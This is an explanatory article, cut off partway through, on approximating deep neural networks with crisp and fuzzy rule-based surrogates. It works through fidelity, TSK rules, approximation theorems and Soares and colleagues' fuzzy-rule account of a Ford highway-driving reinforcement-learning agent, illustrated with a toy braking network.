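# Explaining Deep Learning Models with Rule-Based Approximations and Visualisation

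## What does it mean to explain a deep network with rules?

A deep neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through several layers of simple arithmetic units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network often predicts well, but someone who reads all its weights still cannot tell why it rejected a loan application or braked a car.

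Rule-based approximation is one way to give a readable account of a deep network. The researcher leaves the trained network (the teacher) unchanged and fits a second model (the surrogate) to its outputs. The surrogate consists of rules such as "IF the gap is short AND the cars are closing fast THEN brake". People can read these rules one at a time and, when the rules involve only a few inputs, draw them as regions on a chart. The conditions in a rule may be crisp, meaning either true or false, or fuzzy, meaning true to a degree between 0 and 1.

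### Why weights do not read as reasons

Very small networks do translate directly into rules. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example with five yes-or-no inputs and one output unit. The weights on inputs x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the unit has a bias, a fixed starting amount, of −9. The unit adds the weights of whichever inputs are on to the bias, and switches on if the total exceeds zero. With x1 and x2 on and x5 off, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, so the output is on whatever x3 and x4 happen to be. With x5 on as well, the total can drop to −3. Working through the combinations leaves three rules:

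- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN on
- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN on
- IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN on

This exact translation works because each weight pushes the output in a known direction by a known amount, which is no longer true in networks of ordinary size. One obstacle is the number of weights: Craven was writing about networks with hundreds or thousands, and large ones now have billions. A worse obstacle is the hidden units, which sit between input and output and combine several inputs at once. Because of them, the effect of one input can depend on the values of others, and can even change direction, so a reader cannot tell from any single weight what that input does. Hidden units are also often hard to name because, as Craven notes, a feature that means something to a person may be spread across many of them, while each one takes part in several features.

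As a toy example, suppose a network controls a car's brakes and has two inputs, the gap d to the car ahead in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. It has learned to brake when v exceeds 0.2 times d, which means it brakes whenever the gap would close in under five seconds at the current closing speed. Anyone who knew this formula would not need a surrogate. Normally, though, the formula is hidden in the weights, and an observer can only feed in values of d and v and see whether the network brakes.

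### Fitting rules to the teacher's outputs

To build a surrogate, the researcher collects a set of inputs, runs the teacher on each one and records its output. This can be the class that the teacher chose or the probabilities that it gave to each class, which carry more information. A learning algorithm then fits rules to these input-output pairs, using the teacher's outputs in place of true labels. Finally, the researcher runs the teacher and surrogate on inputs not used for fitting and counts how often they agree. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on extracting crisp rules and found that the great majority of methods follow some version of this scheme.

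To explain a network, Craven treats its classifications as the ground truth, even where they differ from the real labels. If a diagnostic network classifies a sick patient as healthy, a good surrogate does too.

The teacher network can also label as many invented inputs as the researcher wants. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents TREPAN, an algorithm that uses this advantage to grow a decision tree, a branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom amounts to one rule. Few training examples reach the bottom of a tree, so an ordinary tree-learning program has little data for choosing tests there. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests higher up and uses the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. However, TREPAN draws the value of each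 feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality, and the tree must then match the network's behaviour on those too.

For the braking network, a very small crisp surrogate might be:

IF d < 25 AND v > 5 THEN brake, OTHERWISE maintain speed.

Whenever this rule fires, the network also brakes, because 0.2 times a gap below 25 is always less than 5. But the rule misses many cases where the network brakes, such as a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 3 m/s. If inputs are spread evenly over gaps up to 50 m and closing speeds up to 10 m/s, the network brakes on half of them and the rule catches half of those, so the two agree on 75% of all inputs.

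That percentage is the rule's fidelity, the degree to which the surrogate's outputs agree with the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity depends on which inputs are chosen. The same rule scores 100% on a quiet road where every gap is above 10 m and no car closes faster than 2 m/s, because both models maintain speed throughout. Simple agreement is the crudest measure of fidelity.

Accuracy measures how often a model's outputs match the true labels, whereas fidelity measures how often the extracted rules or tree give the same output as the network. Craven and Shavlik measured both on examples held back from training. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was 84.5% accurate and the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the network was 90.6% accurate and the tree 87.6%,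 but they agreed on only 85.7% of examples. The tree therefore matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. Because the task has two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, and these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the examples. Those cases raise the tree's accuracy, but they count as errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

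All the surrogates described so far are global, meaning that they cover the network's behaviour over every input of interest. A local explanation covers only the surroundings of a single input. In the usual procedure, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe it, the researcher generates slight variations on that input, records the teacher's output for each and fits a simple model to the results. For a car 10 m behind another and closing at 6 m/s, a local explanation might be that the network would stop braking if the closing speed fell to 2 m/s. This threshold is correct for a 10 m gap but wrong for most others. Of the 81 distinct methods in the review, 78 are global.

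Surrogates are also post-hoc explanations, meaning they are built after the network is trained and leave it unchanged. The alternative is a model that people can read from the start. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put decision trees, rule lists and scoring systems in that class. They reserve "explainability" for techniques that account for a model's predictions from outside, often only by querying it, and warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. A rule list that makes the decisions itself describes them exactly, whereas a surrogate with 94% fidelity disagrees with the network in about one case in seventeen.

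Rules can also be trained directly on the true labels, without a network. Craven argues for using the network because networks suit some problems better than rule learners do, and the TREPAN results give that some support. On the heart records, C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, reached 71.0% accuracy when it learned from the labels, almost eleven points below the tree that learned from the network. Vidal and Ferry argue instead that one can often choose a simple model without losing accuracy, because many quite different models predict about equally well on many tasks, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Both arguments can be right for different tasks. The TREPAN comparison covers only four data sets and the tree learners of the early 1990s, so it shows that learning from a network can produce a more accurate tree, but it is little evidence of how often that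 happens today. The choice hardly arises where a network is already in use, because a separate readable model would not explain the network's decisions.

### Inside the network or outside it

The recipe above is a form of pedagogical extraction, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Decompositional extraction derives rules for each hidden and output unit, then chains them together to link the network's inputs to its outputs. Eclectic methods use the hidden units but produce rules that relate only inputs to outputs.

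El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Many early methods searched for rules. Decompositional ones searched each unit for sets of incoming weights large enough to switch it on, as in the five-input example. But n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules that join conditions with AND, since each input can appear as true, appear as false or be left out. Five inputs give 243 rules and twenty give about 3.5 billion. For a single unit, the sign of each weight determines whether its input must appear as true or false, which cuts the count to 2ⁿ, still over a million for twenty inputs. Early programs therefore limited the number of conditions in a rule, at the risk of missing rules that need more.

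Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, introduced a method that produces more compact rules. It groups a unit's incoming links by similar weight, gives every link in a group the group's average, drops the groups that never affect the outcome and retrains the biases to make up for the changes. It then writes rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". In Craven's five-input network, where three of the weights have the same size, this form reduces his three rules to one: the output is on when x1 is on and at least two of "x2 on", "x3 on" and "x5 off" hold.

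This approach assumes that units are nearly always fully on or fully off, so that each one behaves like a true-or-false statement. Towell and Shavlik considered the assumption mild. Craven objected that hidden units in trained networks often take intermediate values. Craven also argued that writing rules for each unit produces more rules as the network grows, even when what the network has learned is no more complicated. Towell and Shavlik accepted that extracted rules will miss some cases and wrongly include others unless they reproduce the network exactly.

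Pedagogical extraction goes back to at least 1988, when Saito and Nakano published a method that, as Craven describes it, searched through candidate rules and tested each one by feeding inputs to the network and reading off its classifications. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, recast rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search, in which the learner can query the network. The survey *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) equates the pedagogical approach with this learning view, and so credits Craven and Shavlik with introducing it and Andrews and colleagues with naming it in 1995. (In his thesis, Craven calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional ones "local", which is not what those words mean now.) Learning from queries works with any opaque model, including a network of any shape or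 a group of networks.

A method that can inspect a network's internals can prove that a rule is valid, whereas a pedagogical method can only test the rule on samples. Craven describes a method by Gallant that uses the range of inputs a rule allows to calculate the range of values each unit can reach. In the braking network, the conditions d < 25 and v > 5 imply that v − 0.2d is always above zero, so the network brakes for every input the rule covers. In networks with hidden layers, Gallant's method may reject a broad but valid rule because it treats the hidden units as if they varied independently.

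According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, research on rule extraction was plentiful in the 1990s and then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had faded. It has increased again in recent years, along with wider concern about opaque models.

### Fuzzy rules, with numbers

Crisp rules switch abruptly at a threshold. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the rule given earlier brakes at a gap of 24.9 m but not at 25.1 m, although nothing changes in the network between those two gaps. Fuzzy rules let a condition change gradually from true to false.

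Fuzzy rules use fuzzy sets, an idea from Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). A fuzzy set has a membership function, which assigns each thing a grade between 0 and 1. An ordinary set is the special case in which the only grades are 0 and 1, because a thing is either in the set or not. Zadeh's example is the set of numbers "much greater than 1", to which 5 might belong with a grade of 0.01, 10 with 0.2, 100 with 0.95 and 500 with 1. He called such a choice of grades precise, albeit subjective.

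For the braking network, let "gap is short" hold to the degree 1 − d/50, reaching zero at 50 m and staying there. Let "closing fast" hold to the degree v/10, reaching 1 at 10 m/s and staying there. At a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, "short" then holds to 0.8 and "fast" to 0.6. These are not probabilities. The gap is exactly 10 m and nobody is in doubt about it; the 0.8 records how well the word "short" fits. "Long" and "slow" are the complements, with grades of 0.2 and 0.4. Two rules complete the surrogate:

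- IF the gap is short AND closing is fast THEN brake
- IF the gap is long AND closing is slow THEN maintain speed

The firing strength of a fuzzy rule is the degree to which all its conditions hold at once, and is commonly computed by multiplying their grades. The brake rule fires at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the maintain rule at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Zadeh's definition of AND takes the smaller grade, which would give 0.6 and 0.2, but he lists the product as an alternative.

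The two rules must now produce one output. Winner-takes-all applies only the rule with the highest firing strength, so the car brakes. Weighted averaging weights each rule by its firing strength. If braking counts as 1 and maintaining speed as 0, the output is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. The next table compares this pair of rules with the crisp one in three situations.

| Gap and closing speed | Network | Crisp rule | Fuzzy rules: brake / maintain | Weighted average |
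|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, 6 m/s | brakes | brakes | 0.48 / 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 10 m, 3 m/s | brakes | maintains | 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 40 m, 6 m/s | maintains | maintains | 0.12 / 0.32 | 0.27 |

The fuzzy pair gets all three right. The brake rule wins whenever the grades of "short" and "fast" add up to more than 1. Substituting the two membership functions turns this condition into v > 0.2d, which is the network's own formula. The two fuzzy rules therefore match the teacher over the whole range where one crisp rule reached 75%. However, the membership functions were easy to choose because the answer was already known. With an unknown and less regular teacher, it would be less clear how many rules are needed. The pair also fails when the gap is 50 m or more and the closing speed is 10 m/s or more, because neither rule fires there, whereas the network would brake for a car 55 m away and closing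 at 15 m/s.

Rules of this kind are called Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rules, after the three engineers who developed them. The THEN part of a TSK rule is an ordinary mathematical function. If the function is a constant, the rule is zero-order, like the two above. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts TSK rules with the earlier Mamdani type, in which the THEN part is a fuzzy set, such as "brake hard". *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes an example of a TSK system, a hand-designed controller for a simulated underwater vehicle. Each control channel has two inputs, the error and its rate of change. Five overlapping triangular membership functions, from "negative-big" to "positive-big", cover each input. Pairing them gives 25 rules, each with its own constant, and the controller outputs a weighted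 average of these constants. No more than two triangles overlap at any point, so at most four rules are active at once, and a person tracing a command needs to check only those.

A first-order TSK rule has a linear function of the inputs in its THEN part. This suits outputs that vary smoothly, such as how hard to brake. If the brake rule ended in "decelerate at 1 + 0.5v" and the maintain rule in "decelerate at 0", the car closing at 6 m/s would get 0.86 × 4, or about 3.4 m/s². For a system with R rules the general formula is

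output = (f₁y₁ + f₂y₂ + … + f_R y_R) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_R),

where f is a rule's firing strength and y the value of its THEN part, either a constant or a sum b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … over the inputs.

Xiao (2026), in *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression*, uses the first-order form with bell-shaped membership functions, exp(−(x − c)² / 2s²), where c is the centre of the bell and s its width. A clustering algorithm places the centres, and the spread of the data around them sets the widths. The systems in the paper's tabular benchmarks are harder to read than their five rules over eight inputs suggest, because the THEN parts contain 45 coefficients and the IF parts contain 80 centres and widths. The centres and widths also define the words in a rule. Xiao traced one fault to code that recalculated the widths from new data at each prediction, which changed the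 meaning of "short" after the THEN parts had been fitted, even though the rules kept their form.

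## Why can rules imitate a network, and how many does it take?

The two fuzzy braking rules relied on a known formula. When nobody can read the teacher's formula, the argument for using rules depends on mathematical results from the early 1990s. These show that rules can approximate any continuous network output as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs, but they don't establish how many rules are needed.

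### Covering a function with patches

Wang and Mendel (1992), in *Fuzzy basis functions, universal approximation, and orthogonal least-squares learning*, proved that fuzzy systems can approximate any continuous function on a compact set as closely as desired. Kosko (1994), in *Fuzzy Systems as Universal Approximators*, proved the same for additive fuzzy systems, a family that includes TSK systems. A continuous function has no jumps. A compact set of numerical inputs is a bounded region that includes its own edges, such as all gaps from 0 to 50 m combined with all closing speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. Formally, for a function f and any error tolerance ε above zero, there is a fuzzy system F with a finite number of rules such that

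|F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The function f can be a trained network if the network's output is continuous. A network's probability of braking is normally continuous, but the decision to brake or not jumps from one value to the other, so it needs separate treatment.

Kosko's proof treats each rule as a patch that covers part of the function's graph. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and its output never changes faster than the input does. If we cut the input range into ten equal intervals, we can write one rule for each of the form "IF x is in this interval THEN output the network's value at the midpoint". Every input is within 0.05 of a midpoint, so the error is never more than 0.05. Twenty intervals halve this bound. These rules use crisp sets, which have sharp edges, and Kosko (2018), in *Additive Fuzzy Systems*, points out that enough such sets also give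 a uniform approximation. Fuzzy sets smooth the steps between patches, but the accuracy comes mostly from covering the graph with enough small patches. *General Takagi-Sugeno fuzzy systems are universal approximators* extends the result to rules with linear THEN parts and to any continuous membership functions.

Wang and Mendel gave a less direct proof, using the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The theorem is roughly that a family of continuous functions can approximate any continuous function on a compact set arbitrarily closely if it is closed under addition and multiplication and, for any two points, contains a function that takes different values at them. Fuzzy systems with bell-shaped membership functions meet these conditions, partly because the product of two bell curves is another bell curve. But adding or multiplying two systems of ten rules each produces a system of 100, so the proof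 gives no useful limit on the number of rules. Kuncheva (2000) objects more broadly in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?* that such theorems prove that a suitable classifier exists but give no method for building it.

Nor does a small number of rules guarantee a readable surrogate. Let "risky" hold to the degree f(x), where f(x) is the network's own probability of braking, and write two rules:

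- IF the situation is risky THEN 1
- IF the situation is not risky THEN 0

Suppose one rule outputs 1 if x is "risky", another outputs 0 if it is not, and the network's output f(x) is the degree to which x is risky. The weighted average of the two rules is f(x) × 1 + (1 − f(x)) × 0, which is f(x). The rules reproduce the network perfectly but don't explain it, because the network itself defines "risky". Kosko's 2018 paper gives Watkins's general result that two rules can represent any bounded function that is not constant, if its formula goes into their IF parts. In practice, according to Kuncheva, a small rule set usually needs irregular membership functions that no ordinary word describes, while a set that uses simple triangular functions may need a great many rules.

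### Networks that are already rule sets

Rules can reproduce some networks exactly. A radial-basis network has a single layer of hidden units, each with a centre c, which is a point in the space of inputs. A unit's response to an input x falls with the distance ‖x − c‖ as exp(−‖x − c‖² / 2s²), where s sets how quickly the response falls. In the normalised version, each unit also has a constant, and the output is the average of these constants weighted by the responses.

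Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that such a network and a zero-order TSK system can be the same function. With two inputs and bell-shaped membership functions of equal width, a rule fires at

exp(−(x₁ − c₁)² / 2s²) × exp(−(x₂ − c₂)² / 2s²) = exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²] / 2s²).

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and by Pythagoras the sum in square brackets is the squared distance from x to c. The rule's firing strength therefore equals the unit's response. If each unit's constant equals the THEN part of the matching rule, both models compute the same weighted average.

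The braking network can take this form. Dividing the gap by 50 and the closing speed by 10 makes both run from 0 to 1. A "brake" unit is centred at (0, 1), meaning no gap and the top closing speed, and a "maintain" unit at (1, 0), each with a width of 0.5. A car 10 m away and closing at 6 m/s is at (0.2, 0.6). The brake unit responds at 0.67 and the maintain unit at 0.14, so the output is 0.83. Points equally far from both centres lie on the line v = 0.2d, which is the network's own boundary.

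Jang and Sun set five conditions:

- There is one rule for each hidden unit.
- Every THEN part is a constant.
- The membership functions within a rule are bell curves of the same width.
- AND means multiplication.
- Both models combine their outputs in the same way, by weighted average or weighted sum.

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, argued that the equivalence needs a sixth condition, that each membership function appear in only one rule. Most fuzzy systems break this condition, since "hot" may appear both in a rule for hot, dry weather and in one for hot, humid weather. In their example, four rules share four membership functions, so the centres of the matching units form a rectangle. Further training moves the centres off the rectangle, and translating the network back into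 rules then takes eight membership functions, including two different definitions of "hot". Jang replied in print that the equivalence concerned how outputs are calculated, not training, and that each rule can have its own membership functions from the start. The equivalence then holds, but a reader has to learn what "hot" means in every rule. Andersen and colleagues' alternative is to keep the centres on a grid during training.

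If all rules have the same width and the strongest one decides the class, only the centre nearest the input matters. Kuncheva proves that such a rule set is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest labelled example. *Deep Learning Systems with Linguistic Interpretability in Manufacturing Image Classifications* (Xi, 2023) uses the radial-basis form to put a layer of fuzzy rules at the end of an image network, but the earlier layers remain opaque.

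Most networks use weighted sums of their inputs rather than distances to centres. In a multilayer perceptron, each hidden unit passes its weighted sum, z, through a fixed curve. The classic choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, rewrote a perceptron with one hidden layer exactly as fuzzy rules, one for each hidden unit. The sigmoid is the membership function for "roughly greater than zero", and the unit's outgoing weight becomes the THEN part.

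To give each input its own condition, the translation has to split σ(a + b) into σ(a) and σ(b). Neither AND nor OR does this. The operator that does, i-or, is

p ∗ q = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

It works because the odds corresponding to the degree σ(a), σ(a) / (1 − σ(a)), equal eᵃ. Adding a and b therefore multiplies their odds, and the formula turns the product back into a degree. The next table compares i-or with two common versions of AND and OR.

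| Two degrees | AND (product) | OR (larger) | i-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Two high degrees reinforce each other, two low ones pull each other down, and a high one can make up for a low one. Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, compare this to judging a car overall, where good comfort can offset poor acceleration. People reason like that, but not in IF-THEN form. When conditions compensate for each other, no single one is necessary or sufficient, so a reader must weigh them all together, much as they would the network's weights. There are also many conditions, since 100 hidden units and 20 inputs give 2,000.

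Mantas and colleagues say that exact translation in general offers the "same comprehension, but with other words". Their own version has only two rules, whose conditions compare the input with each hidden unit's weights. They consider these rules highly understandable, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. In it, the network should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on, which two short crisp rules can state. The extracted rule for "on" compares the input with two nearly identical lists of weights and includes the condition that −0.5 is approximately larger than 0. For some models, optimisation can find exact crisp trees or rules, which at least keep the ordinary AND.

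### The price of a full grid

Ten intervals were enough for one input. With ten intervals on each input, two inputs give 100 boxes and three give 1,000. In general, k terms on each of n inputs give kⁿ combinations, and a full grid has one rule for each combination. With three terms, such as "short", "medium" and "long", on each of 20 inputs, the grid has 3²⁰ rules, or about 3.5 billion, which would take about 110 years to read at one per second. A search for crisp rules over 20 yes-or-no inputs involves the same number.

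In *Global Stability of Generalized Additive Fuzzy Systems*, Kosko (1998) attributes this exponential growth to "blind" approximation, in which the designer knows nothing about the function's form. If a teacher has 20 inputs but uses only two, and those two can be identified, nine rules are enough to imitate it with three terms per input. Kosko also shows that a limited number of rules should go first to the function's peaks and troughs, then wherever the remaining error is largest. This slows the growth but does not stop it. Kosko's 2018 paper adds that tuning a fuzzy system with only four inputs is often intractable.

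Ren, Chang and colleagues (2024) still list having too many rules among the main problems of fuzzy networks on data with many inputs. They also list vanishing gradients, where the signals used to adjust the rules during training shrink towards zero. This can happen when a rule's strength is calculated by multiplying the degrees to which its conditions are true. A rule with 100 conditions, each true to the degree 0.9, fires at only about 0.00003.

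### Decisions that jump

The approximation theorems do not cover a network's final decisions, because these are discontinuous. If "brake" is coded as 1 and "maintain speed" as 0, the braking network's decision jumps between them at v = 0.2d. A continuous fuzzy system has to pass through 0.5 between these values, so its error always reaches about one half near the boundary. More rules can narrow the strip where this happens but cannot remove it.

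One remedy is to approximate the network's continuous score with rules and then apply the network's own threshold. If the error in the score stays below 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5, the rules and the network can disagree only where the network's score is between 0.45 and 0.55. That region may be a thin strip or contain a large share of all inputs, depending on how steeply the score changes.

The other remedy is to allow errors at the boundary as long as they take up little of the region. Kuncheva shows that fuzzy classifiers can approximate any class boundary in this sense. If we divide each of the braking network's inputs into k intervals and assign one decision to each of the k² boxes, the boundary runs diagonally through k boxes. The decision is wrong in half of each of these boxes, so the rules disagree with the network on 1/(2k) of the region. With four boxes the disagreement is 25%,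 the same as the crisp rule's error in the earlier example. Reducing it to 5% takes 100 boxes, and reducing it to 1% takes 2,500.

Making the grid fuzzy does not necessarily help. Kuncheva proves that when a fuzzy classifier contains every combination of terms and the strongest rule decides, it is equivalent to a lookup table of boxes, whatever the shape of its membership functions. The two fuzzy braking rules are not equivalent to such a table because they use only two of the four combinations. If rules for "short and slow" and "long and fast" are added, the strongest rule changes only at 25 m and at 5 m/s, and fidelity falls from 100% to 75%. Weighted averaging returns fidelity to 100% if the two added rules output 0.5 and the car brakes whenever the average exceeds 0.5.

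### Rules only where the data lie

Real inputs usually occupy a small part of the grid. Cars are rarely 2 m apart and closing at 10 m/s, and almost no combination of pixel values looks like a handwritten digit. A surrogate can therefore leave most combinations without a rule. Soares, Angelov and colleagues built their rules around data when they approximated a highway-driving network in 2020, and ended up with 81 groups of regions, which they call MegaClouds.

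Panda and Kosko (2021), in *Bayesian Pruned Random Rule Foams for XAI*, used fuzzy rules to imitate a network that classifies handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. A grid with three terms per pixel would need about 10³⁷⁴ rules, but each of their fuzzy systems had 1,000. For each image in turn, their algorithm finds the nearest rule centre and moves it towards the image if the two belong to the same class, or away if they don't. A few large rules end up covering the interior of each class, while many small ones cover the boundaries, where mistakes are most common.

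The network was 96.62% accurate. A combination of 24 fuzzy systems trained on its outputs reached about 95.9%, and 96.52% after Panda and Kosko dropped the 20 least influential systems separately for each image. These figures don't measure fidelity, which is how often the combined systems agree with the network. Two models with error rates of about 3.4% and 3.5% could disagree on almost 7% of images if they misclassified different ones.

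Placing rules by the data also loses the theorem's guarantee, which covered every point in the region. Between and beyond the samples, nothing limits how much the surrogate can differ from the teacher, and weighted averaging can hide the problem. Suppose the data in the two-unit braking example contain no closing speeds above 10 m/s. At a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 40 m/s, the brake rule fires at only about 0.00000001, but the maintain rule fires at far less. The weighted average therefore exceeds 0.999999, a strong "brake", whatever the network does there. Panda and Kosko's measure of uncertainty would not flag this, because it rises when conflicting rules share the weight, and here one rule has nearly all of it. The firing strengths before averaging do show that no rule was built for such a case.

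## How was a highway-driving network turned into fuzzy rules?

Soares, Angelov and colleagues used fuzzy rules to approximate a network that Ford had trained to drive in simulated highway traffic. Their paper, *Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization*, was a collaboration between Lancaster University and Ford that appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2021. The method picks out typical situations, or prototypes, from a record of the network's driving. In a new situation, the rules give the action of the most similar prototype.

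With 4,443 prototypes, the rules agreed with the network on 98.94% of test samples. Merging the prototypes into 81 MegaClouds lowered agreement to 97.88%. A model that always kept its speed and lane would have scored about 85%, which makes these figures less impressive.

### The driving network

The teacher network comes from *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019). In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The mapping it learns from situations to actions is called its policy. This agent drove one car around a three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars, making one decision per second.

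The network received 27 numbers. Of these, 24 gave the relative distance and velocity, both along and across the road, of the nearest car ahead and behind in each of the three lanes. The other three were the agent's own speed, position across the road and sideways velocity. The agent had 12 possible actions, each combining one of four speed options (hold speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or brake hard at 4 m/s²) with staying in lane, moving left or moving right.

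The reward had three equally weighted parts, which penalised the wrong speed, the wrong lane and too short a gap. The part for speed was

exp(−(v − v_des)² / 10) − 1,

where v is the car's speed and v_des the desired speed. If the desired speed is 30 m/s, driving at 30 m/s earns 0, at 28 m/s −0.33 and at 25 m/s −0.92. A perfect decision therefore earned zero in total, and the trained agent averaged about −0.025.

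For each action, the network outputs a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Rewards count for 10% less with each second of delay, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. During training, the Q-value of the action just taken moves towards

r + 0.9 × (the Q-value of the best next action),

where r is the reward just received. Picking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. A double deep Q-network reduces this bias by keeping two copies of the network: the current copy picks the next action and an older copy supplies its value. Nageshrao and colleagues used two hidden layers of 100 units, which comes to about 14,000 weights and biases, and trained for 10,000 drives of up to 200 decisions each.

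They also wrote a safety check by hand. It requires the gap to another car, minus three times the closing speed, to exceed 15 m. If the agent is closing on the car ahead and fails this test, the check brakes hard when a collision is two seconds away or less, brakes normally when it is two to three seconds away and otherwise maintains speed. Before a lane change, it applies the same test to the cars ahead and behind in the new lane. Agents trained without the check always ended up colliding, and the check still had to intervene occasionally after training.

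The driving system therefore already contained some crisp IF-THEN rules. Soares and colleagues do not state whether their data contain the network's own choices or the actions that remained after the safety check. If the data contain the checked actions, some of the fuzzy rules approximate those crisp rules and not the network.

Ford ran the trained agent in simulation and supplied about 257,000 samples, each pairing a situation with an action. At one decision per second, that is about 71 hours of driving. However, the samples have only 20 inputs and 8 actions. They lack the actions that combine a lane change with accelerating or hard braking, as well as the inputs for the agent's own speed and all the sideways velocities. They also include an extra input, the relative velocity between the agent and the car in the centre.

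Soares and colleagues do not explain these differences. Ford may have used a different version of the network or left some inputs out of the data. Omitted inputs would limit fidelity, because the rules would give the same output for two situations that differ only in a missing input, even when the network gives different outputs.

### Eight rules for following a car

Some of the same engineers had already turned a simpler agent into rules. In *Interpretable Approximation of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2019), Nageshrao, Costa and Filev proposed doing this with if-then rules. A related Ford patent application, *Interpreting Data of Reinforcement Learning Agent Controller* (2020), contains a full example. Its agent only follows the car ahead, as adaptive cruise control does. It has three inputs (the distance to that car, the relative speed and its own previous acceleration) and outputs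 an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s².

A clustering algorithm grouped the agent's data into eight clusters and made one first-order TSK rule from each. With all inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one of the rules is

IF distance is about 0.36 AND relative speed is about 0.30 AND previous acceleration is about 0.85 THEN output = 7.79 × distance − 12.11 × relative speed + 2.57 × previous acceleration.

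Each "about" in the rules is a bell-shaped membership function with its own width. The eight rules each have three centres, three widths and three coefficients, which makes 72 numbers, few enough to print on a page.

The individual rules are still hard to interpret. In the rule above, a longer distance raises the output. A neighbouring rule, centred at 0.29, 0.28 and 0.79, has a coefficient of −2.46 for distance, so a longer distance lowers the output there. The two rules overlap, and the system blends them by weighted averaging. An engineer who read only one of them could misunderstand how the agent responds to distance.

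The patent, granted in 2023, also covers using the rules to control the vehicle. However, its comparisons with standard car-following formulas test the network, not the rules.

The highway agent chooses from a short list of actions, so Soares and colleagues could use zero-order rules, whose THEN part is the name of an action. Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026) later returned to agents with continuous controls in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*.

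### From samples to prototypes

Soares and colleagues first rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that distances in metres do not swamp speeds in metres per second. They then split the samples by action and process each group separately, one sample at a time. The first sample for an action becomes its first prototype. For each later sample x, the algorithm calculates a density,

D(x) = 1 / (1 + z²), where z² = ‖x − μ‖² / ‖σ‖².

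Here μ is the mean of the samples, ‖x − μ‖ is the distance from x to that mean, and ‖σ‖² is the total variance over all inputs. With a single input, z is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. The density is 1 at the mean, 0.5 at one standard deviation, 0.2 at two and 0.1 at three. This bell-like curve is a Cauchy function.

The name "density" is misleading, because this quantity measures closeness to the overall mean, not how many samples lie nearby. If the samples form two separate groups of equal size, the density is highest in the empty space between them.

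A sample becomes a new prototype if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its density is at least as high as that of every existing prototype.
- Its density is no higher than that of any existing prototype.
- It is further from the nearest prototype than that prototype's radius, which starts at 0.5.

The braking network from the earlier sections illustrates the tests, with the gap divided by 50 and the closing speed by 10. If the "brake" samples are spread evenly over the region where the network brakes, their mean is a gap of 16.7 m and a closing speed of 6.7 m/s, and their total variance is 1/9. In this example, "brake" already has two prototypes, one at 20 m and 7 m/s with a density of 0.95 and one at 30 m and 9 m/s with a density of 0.47.

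| New sample | Density | Distance to nearest prototype | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m, 6.6 m/s | 0.999 | 0.07 | New prototype (highest density) |
| 45 m, 10 m/s | 0.20 | 0.32 | New prototype (lowest density) |
| 10 m, 6 m/s | 0.83 | 0.22 | Joins the prototype at 20 m and 7 m/s |

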